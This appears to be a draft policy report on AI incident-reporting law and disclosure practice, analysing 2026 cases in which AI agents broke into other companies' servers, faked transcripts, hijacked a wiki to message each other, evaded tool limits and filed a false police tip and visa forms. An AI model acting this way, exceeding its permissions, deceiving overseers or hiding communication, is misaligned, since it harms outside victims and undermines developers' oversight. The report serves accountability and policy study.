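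Anyone may report an incident to Cal OES, so Hugging Face could have done so. The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. Reporting this way may be risky for an employee, because SB 53's own protection from retaliation doesn't mention reports to Cal OES, though the older Labor Code rule might still protect her.

The largest developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could warn the state about a dangerous prototype before anything goes wrong. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also proposes changes to SB 53, notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

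### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, Davis Polk writes. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

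Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on the same day and has the same two maximum penalties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Its 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its investigation to finish (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028.

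California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York and Illinois will get reports sooner than California, but the reports will cover the same few events.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

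The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns that phrase into a number of days for companies that sign it, which the act itself doesn't do. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

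The first report under the code must cover much more than California's:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do.

If the developer doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report and sends it anyway. The final report adds an analysis of the causes and any related near misses.

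Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers report incidents to national authorities, which can then quickly order corrections, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

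The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to supplying incomplete information. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The deadlines

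| Rules | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | State agency and attorney general |
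| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
| EU code | Updates, then the final report | Every 4 weeks, then within 60 days of resolving the incident | Same |
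| Article 73, once the high-risk duties apply | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities |

### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU code and sells its models in Europe. In February 2027, during an internal hacking test, an agent running on an unreleased frontier model breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million. On day 0, the developer's staff learn that their agent did it.

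| Rules | Must it report? | By when, if so | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Day 15 | Did the agent deceive its developer, and did this show a materially higher catastrophic risk? |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Day 3 | Same |
| Illinois | Probably not | Day 3 | Same |
| EU code | Probably | Day 5 | Is the breach "serious", and does an unreleased model count? |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Arguably | Without undue delay | Does "serious harm to property" include digital damage? |
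| AI Act, Article 73 | No | – | None; the agent isn't a high-risk system |

Three of the four American categories require deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage, and $2 million is 0.2% of that amount. The only category left is deception, which has three conditions.

The agent must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Forging its own activity log would probably count, but using a security gap that nobody had closed probably would not.

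The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because the test was designed to measure whether a model can hack, not to make the agent deceive the company.

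The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to judge, because the developer has to decide how much a $2 million break-in raises the risk of a $1 billion one. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the state wants reports partly so that it can answer such questions, but the developer has to answer them to know whether it must report.

LawAI explains that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, and that "property" in it seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of its examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. That suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

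The AI Act also applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market. If the test had included a released model as well as the prototype, the developer would have a clearer duty to report, and leaving out the prototype would make the report misleading.

If the developer files on day 5, its first update is due by day 33. If it has fixed the fault and dealt with the harm by day 40, its final report is due by day 100.

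Suppose the servers belong to a hospital, and the break-in has put patients in danger but hasn't hurt anyone yet. California's 24-hour rule may not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and the break-in may not become one until a patient is injured. The developer should call the hospital and the police anyway.

A sensible developer would send a short report to every regulator by day 3, even if its lawyers think the law doesn't require one. The Commission has made clear that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's SB 53 contains no such assurance, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to hold back there. If the company decides not to report, whoever made that decision should write down which condition the incident failed to meet, and on what evidence.

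### When day 0 begins

In the example, staff learn everything at once, which is a simplification. In the Hugging Face incident, different teams at OpenAI saw warning signs from late May, but nobody there connected the agents to the break-in until 20 July.

Under the EU code, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, and a report to California would have been due by 4 August if SB 53 had applied. Someone could argue for an earlier date, because the code also covers cases where a company suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". Neither text settles whether an on-call engineer's suspicion counts as the company's. A developer should assume it does and record when anyone first suspected a link.

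A deadline that starts with discovery also favours companies that don't look hard for incidents, since a company that takes months to notice one can still meet a 72-hour deadline. LawAI therefore wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This seems at least as important as shortening the deadline.

### Has anyone reported an incident under SB 53?

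There is no public record of a report under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't show it filed anything with Cal OES.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders can't check because the reports are confidential. The first annual summary may say how many reports were filed, but a total of zero could mean either that nothing met the definition or that companies didn't report incidents that did.

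Snow's conclusion became harder to defend on 26 August, when the outside investigators published their evidence of faked transcripts. The faked transcripts look a lot like agents deceiving their developer, though OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its monitors use. Cal OES could still reasonably conclude that the deception didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. It should explain that reasoning publicly, since other developers will treat the decision as a precedent.

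A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That's fair, because a stolen laptop shouldn't be treated like a biological weapon. But about 700 agents breaking into another company is much closer to what the legislature had in mind. Its findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns.

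### What the EU AI Office and California did

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. LawAI describes other incidents that may have gone unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

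OpenAI did report another case from the spring, but apparently late. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it.

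Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. They also can't tell which deadline applied. If taking over the wiki was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its agents were involved. If it was only strange behaviour that harmed nobody, the code may not have required a report at all. The Commission hasn't announced any enforcement action, and its spokesperson said it remained in close contact with OpenAI.

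California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He can bring a case under SB 53 even if no incident went unreported, because he can also penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework or making misleading statements about it.

One such complaint is already public. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released its Astra models without doing so. If the group is right, this would be easier to prove than a missing incident report, because the attorney general would need to compare OpenAI's promise with what it published and wouldn't have to decide what counts as deception by an AI agent.

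The attorney general may depend on groups like this to find violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Governor Gavin Newsom has also ordered state agencies to recommend widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face break-in. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law.

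LawAI proposes that developers report certain events whether or not they cause harm. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack, disruption of critical infrastructure and any case in which a model gets round its developer's controls. Staff could recognise most of these without estimating catastrophic risk, so the agent's behaviour in the worked example would clearly be reportable. LawAI would also let Cal OES compel records and testimony and warn other developers that might have the same weakness.

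The main difficulty is the volume of reports. Agents get around minor controls fairly often in testing, and if every case needs a report, Cal OES could miss the important ones. California could require a prompt report when an agent reaches a system outside the company, gains administrator access or tampers with its own logs, and a quarterly count of the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also says that California needs to get the sorting of incident information right early, because this choice will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

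### What federal authorities and courts did

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the investigation had begun in the summer and that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said it had sent such demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

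The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need an incident to meet any definition in an AI law. It can investigate whether a company told customers that its safeguards worked when its staff knew otherwise. An internal safety report could be important evidence in such a case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this power, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

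Members of Congress mostly sent letters. They have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local, and House Democrats sent their questions about the dismissed researchers in late October. A company can ignore a letter from individual members, even if that hurts its reputation. Ignoring a committee's subpoena is risky, but the majority party normally controls subpoenas.

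OpenAI also faces a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The plaintiffs will get little direct help from the state reporting laws. Only California's attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53's reporting rules, and private citizens can't sue under New York's, according to IRMI. The plaintiffs have to rely on older law and show that OpenAI wronged them in particular. If the case gets far enough, though, the court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents that no incident report would contain.

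If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, prosecutors could probably have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. LawAI thinks there is a reasonable argument for applying that law to developers whose agents break into other companies, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no employee wanted the break-in. LawAI suggests that Congress extend the law to developers who recklessly let their agents break in.

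### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six signatories agreed to an accord at the White House on how AI developers should manage safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among those who signed. The signatories promised to maintain internal controls, let outsiders audit them and have their boards review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, so officials cannot use it to order an audit or fine a company that skips one.

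The promises may still have some legal weight. If a company advertises that outsiders audit its safety controls and then doesn't let them, the FTC could call that deceptive. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Both routes depend on somebody finding out that the company broke its promise. Neither would help if the company chose a friendly auditor and gave it a narrow task, because it would have kept its promise.

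The accord fits the Trump administration's wider policy. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order against what he saw as excessive state regulation of AI and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. His administration argues that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that the country needs a single, light national standard to stay ahead in AI.

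Self-policing has advantages that its critics usually underrate. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and they can change a rule in a week. OpenAI required monitoring of all tests with tools within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, while California was still working out how to amend its definition. The public also knows most of what it does about that incident because OpenAI chose to publish a long report and give outsiders access. SB 53 required neither, and a report of a few sentences could have met its requirements.

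The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for incident reporting. The three states share a definition, SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, and start-ups that haven't trained a frontier model don't have to report. A developer that has to satisfy all three states can use one form and meet the shortest deadline.

Critics of self-policing point to OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. The company decided which weeks the outside investigators could examine, and it dismissed their technical contact within days of the accord. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regrets the loss of his earlier bill, SB 1047, and believes it would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Newsom's office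 replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

Arnold and Llerena also note that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. By late July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment, according to KQED. Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its systems. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may have chosen not to disclose them. A legal duty on all developers to disclose incidents would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

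Some critics of state regulation want binding rules too, but from Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning. That would address the patchwork of state laws and give inspectors more expertise than a state emergency office is likely to have. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. If Congress adopted SB 53's definition as a national standard and overrode stricter state laws, the whole country would have a reporting law that didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in.

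The administration's argument is strongest for technical safeguards, where a detailed law could be out of date before it took effect. It is much weaker for incident reports. Telling a confidential office that an agent has broken into another company takes an afternoon and doesn't commit the developer to any particular way of building or testing its models.

Lawmakers could make reporting easier still by protecting companies that report promptly. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers in Europe. It should protect a company from punishment for the fault it reports, unless the company was reckless, but anyone harmed should still be able to sue. A company that hid the incident would get no protection, and its maximum fine would need to be well above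 $1 million.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: no page was supplied for the FTC probe, the class action, the White House accord or federal bills on safety review. The FTC passage rests on the state-of-AI summary and the accord on your brief. I know only that the class action exists, and I left out the safety-review bills because I had no facts about them. Article 73's deadlines, the December 2025 executive order, the FTC's remedies and NASA's pilot scheme come from general knowledge and need a source check. I named *Trust but Verify* after its lead writer, Singer, because the page lists Ziosi as one of twelve authors. -->

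## Telling those harmed, investors and the public

California's emergency office keeps incident reports confidential, so filing one doesn't warn the people at risk. In July 2026 Anthropic had to warn three organisations that its models had reached their systems during hacking tests. Two of them didn't know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models got in through common weaknesses such as poor passwords, which anyone else could have used until the owners fixed them.

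### Whom to tell first

Developers should first tell the people who can still limit the harm, because a few hours can make a difference to them. In July, these included people outside the three organisations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems downloaded. The site that hosted the package could remove it, and the owners of those systems could delete their copies.

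People who suffered harm but can do less about it, such as customers whose records an agent copied, come next. The organisation that held the records often has the legal duty to tell these customers, and needs the facts from the developer to do so.

Investors and the public should usually be told last, and at the same time as each other. An earlier announcement could alert criminals to a weakness before its owner has fixed it. But if the public can limit the harm, telling them becomes the most urgent step. For example, when GPT-4o began flattering people, its users could protect themselves by distrusting its advice.

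| Recipient | When | Contents | What the company can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can limit the harm | Within hours, by phone and then in writing | What the model did, with times and addresses; what to check or switch off; the relevant logs; a contact who answers at night | The cause, if still unknown; anything about other victims |
| Others affected | Within days | What happened to their data or property; what they can do about it; what the company still doesn't know | Details that would help someone repeat the attack |
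| Investors and the public | Once the owners have fixed the weaknesses, or on a fixed date if they are slow | A full incident report, or a short one with a date for the next | Unrepaired weaknesses, personal data, names of victims who want privacy |

The company also has to settle who warns the victims when someone else runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's assessment followed 80 days later. Each side could easily assume that the other has warned the victims, so the testing contract should name the one responsible.

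### What a public incident report should contain

A reader should be able to work out from the report what went wrong and how far to trust the company's account. That requires:

- which model acted, what it did and whether the company had released it
- the task, instructions and tools that staff had given it, and any safeguards they had switched off
- four dates: when the incident began, when the company first saw a sign of it, when staff understood it and when they told those affected
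- who suffered harm, and what prevented worse
- which records the company searched, how it searched them and what the search could have missed
- the likely cause, with the evidence for it
- what the company has changed, and what would lead it to reverse the change
- what it has left out, and why
- when it will publish an update.

The company may omit only security weaknesses, personal data and genuine trade secrets, the same exceptions that apply to cuts in an outside investigator's report. Once a weakness is fixed, the company should publish the details it held back.

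### Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using URL shorteners to evade limits on the tool with which Claude fetches web pages.

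Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

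Claude also filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load.

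The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the delay was closer to three months. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

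| 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it, so most of the delay came from poor monitoring. The other nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic may have wanted to check its other cases and tell all the agencies together, but it could have phoned the police on 28 September with the date, the text and the name of the case, which were all they needed.

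The police also pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" fairly describes what happened. But in Philadelphia a spam filter prevented the harm, and a detective who read the tip might have spent days on it.

Against the list of contents, the report does well on some points and less well on others.

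| Content | What Anthropic published | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | The model, its task and the wording of the tip | Good |
| Instructions | No logins, purchases, personal data or destructive submissions, but no ban on submitting forms | Good; it exposes Anthropic's own mistake |
| Who was affected | Notified agencies, without their names | Reasonable, though the names soon came out |
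| Cause | Mostly "persistence": Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping | Fits the visa forms better than the tip |
| Changes | No live internet in internal evaluations until monitoring can "reliably catch" such behaviour; changes to training | Good, though late |
| Completeness | Covers cases "identified to date" | Honest, and calls for an update |

Nothing seems to have stood in the model's way, so persistence is a poor explanation for the tip. Anthropic had sent the model to live websites to perform tasks, and its instructions allowed it to submit forms. Better instructions would have helped, as would using a copy of the website instead of the real one, but training Claude to stop when it meets an obstacle might not have.

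Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The security reason is convincing for a server with a software flaw but weak for a tip form that anyone can fill in. The police identified themselves anyway, and the *New York Times* named the State Department, as Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) notes. A developer should let victims decide whether to come forward, but warn them that reporters may identify them.

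Anthropic was right to suspend live internet access for every internal evaluation, though doing so was disruptive. Ten weeks earlier, on 30 July, it had suspended only the hacking tests that could reach the public internet. The 19 visa applications in August apparently came from other kinds of test, so a general suspension in July would probably have prevented them.

A monitoring tool that Anthropic described on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, had a similar gap. It blocks a model that tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, but in the Philadelphia test Anthropic had given the model that access on purpose.

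### Correcting a report

Anthropic's first report on its hacking tests missed an incident, and the company corrected it well. In July, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It relied on a quick search by AI agents because it wanted to disclose the incidents fast. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, as Anthropic explained on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

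Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. A method that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries, and Anthropic's staff knew what those four looked like when they designed the search. A better check would be for someone else to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic did publish the full transcript of one incident, which outsiders can check.

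A company should send a correction to everyone who received the original, including the victims, and leave the old text online with the change marked and dated. It should also correct any other document that relied on the mistake, because someone who reads only that document would otherwise have no reason to doubt it. In August Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its published rating for the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

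### What investors have to know

American securities law requires companies to disclose some material facts. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 definition, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important, given everything else that is public. For an event that might happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be.

Suppose an agent breaks into another company, and the developer, which has $50 billion in annual revenue, pays $2 million for repairs. The incident could well be material, even though the repair bill is only 0.004% of revenue, if there is also a 5% chance that customers worth $10 billion a year will leave. The expected loss from their leaving is $500 million in annual revenue, or 250 times the repair bill.

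Since December 2023, public companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. A company that decides on a Friday must report by the following Thursday. It can't unreasonably delay the decision.

The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it doesn't yet know a required detail, it must say so and amend the report within four business days of finding out. It can delay the report only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

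The SEC wrote this rule for companies that suffer attacks, so it fits less well when a developer's agent carries one out. It covers events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If an agent breaks into a hospital chain and harms nothing at the developer, the chain may have to report the incident, but the developer may not have to. The developer might still have to mention it in its next quarterly report if the lawsuits are large enough. The victim may have its own reporting deadlines, which is another reason to call it quickly.

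Materiality is also the wrong test for deciding whether to tell anyone other than investors. The false murder tip cost Anthropic almost nothing, so an investor could reasonably have ignored it, but the police needed to know.

A company going public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the description is materially misleading. A developer can't safely warn that its agents "could" reach other organisations' systems if they have already done so. Alphabet was sued over a similar omission. In 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data, and fixed it without telling the public. Alphabet then told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October, an appeals court let the investors' lawsuit proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in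 2024.

Anthropic filed its prospectus in November 2026, after disclosing four break-ins, the visa applications and the false tip. Any warning in it about agents therefore has to treat such events as part of the company's history. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, licensing restrictions or visa action against its staff, as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

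### Sharing incidents with other developers

A developer can also share what it learned with people who were not affected but might make the same mistake. It has three main ways to do this, and each leaves something out.

| | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of each incident, grouped together, with the alleged developer and victims | Anything that never became public; technical causes that reporters didn't learn |
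| OECD's common reporting framework (2025) | Answers to 29 standard questions about the event, the harm and the system, seven of them compulsory | Cases that nobody submits; it is a format and obliges no company to use it |
| Exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities that members share under a 2025 agreement | Developers outside the forum; the public can't see what members share |

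The Philadelphia tip harmed nobody, but it probably still qualifies for the AI Incident Database because the police's spam filter, which was not part of Anthropic's system, stopped it. The database could not have listed the tip before Anthropic disclosed it, so its totals depend partly on how open each developer is. A company with many entries may be more candid than one with few. The OECD's format would make cases easier to compare, since every developer would answer the same questions.

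Private exchange can be faster and more detailed because members needn't worry about teaching attackers. It should also cover suppliers. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which Xinhua names as Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet. Any other developer using that partner would have wanted to hear about the problem the same day.

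### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

An early report may contain errors, alarm people unnecessarily or blame the wrong party. Journalists and investors often remember the first version and miss the correction. A company that waits can check the facts and give one account, which is fairer to victims and to any employee whose decisions the report describes.

These arguments are about publication and don't justify delay in warning victims. A developer can call an affected organisation within the hour and tell it that the facts are uncertain.

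The events of July are a reason to publish quickly. OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days later, and on 30 July it announced three incidents that it might otherwise have missed for months. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report was ready on 26 August, Anthropic would probably have started five weeks later. Anthropic's quick search missed one incident, which left the public with the wrong total for 41 days, but that seems a small drawback compared with the delay.

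A sensible schedule would be a short public notice within a week of the company understanding the incident, an update after a month and a full report when the investigation ends. The notice should state only facts that staff have checked and list the open questions.

Developers also worry that they will suffer for being candid while silent competitors escape. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and hiding it costs $50 million if the truth comes out. If *q* is the chance that it comes out, hiding is cheaper when:

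*q* × $50 million < $10 million

So a company that cares only about money will hide any incident with less than a 20% chance of exposure. The figures are invented, but they show what outsiders can change. The chance of exposure, *q*, rises when staff feel safe to speak and evaluators can read transcripts, and larger penalties for concealment raise the $50 million.

The evidence that candour is punished is mixed. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed more than most of their competitors but are also among the largest developers. Cross reports that after Anthropic's October report, a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and called this "not optional". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) presented this as a crackdown set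 off by Anthropic. But the demand applied to other companies too, so it may have helped Anthropic by making it harder for its competitors to stay silent. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had told them too late.

Officials could do more to protect companies that disclose incidents. When one developer does so, officials could ask every other large developer to search its own logs for the same fault and publish the result by a fixed date. A company that found nothing would have to describe how it searched.

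<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: no page gave the prospectus's risk factor on Anthropic's own agents, so the section says only what such a warning has to reflect; the filing itself needs checking. The SEC rule, the materiality cases, the Google+ settlement, the OECD framework's 29 questions and the Frontier Model Forum agreement come from general knowledge and need a source check. The assessment of Anthropic's October report rests on its introduction and on press accounts of the rest. -->

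## Journalists: what they uncover and how companies should answer

Whether a hidden incident becomes public depends a good deal on reporters. They have published company rules and incidents that no American law required anyone to disclose, but they couldn't make the companies explain them.

### What reporters can and can't do

A reporter can write about a company rule that is legal but alarming, while a regulator usually can't act unless an event fits a legal definition. The reporter does need a source and an editor who thinks readers will care. She can publish within days, and everyone affected can read the story immediately, whereas a report to California's emergency office stays confidential.

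A reporter can also promise to keep a source's name secret. California's constitution stops courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to reveal a source. But this protects the reporter more than the employee who talked to her. The employer can still search its own logs for whoever opened a leaked document, and American law rarely protects the employee from being fired.

Reporters can't compel anyone to answer. When Reuters asked Meta for the revised version of its chatbot rules in August 2025, Meta declined. The New York City Council, which can issue subpoenas, invited AI companies to a hearing in October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come after the speaker's office warned that they could be subpoenaed, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit didn't respond, so the council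 subpoenaed it. Regulators can also fine a company and return a year later, when most reporters have moved on to other stories, to check that it fixed the problem.

### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

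According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Their approval was the most important new fact. Other newspapers had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but that could have been a failure to enforce a good rule. The document showed that the written rule permitted the flirting.

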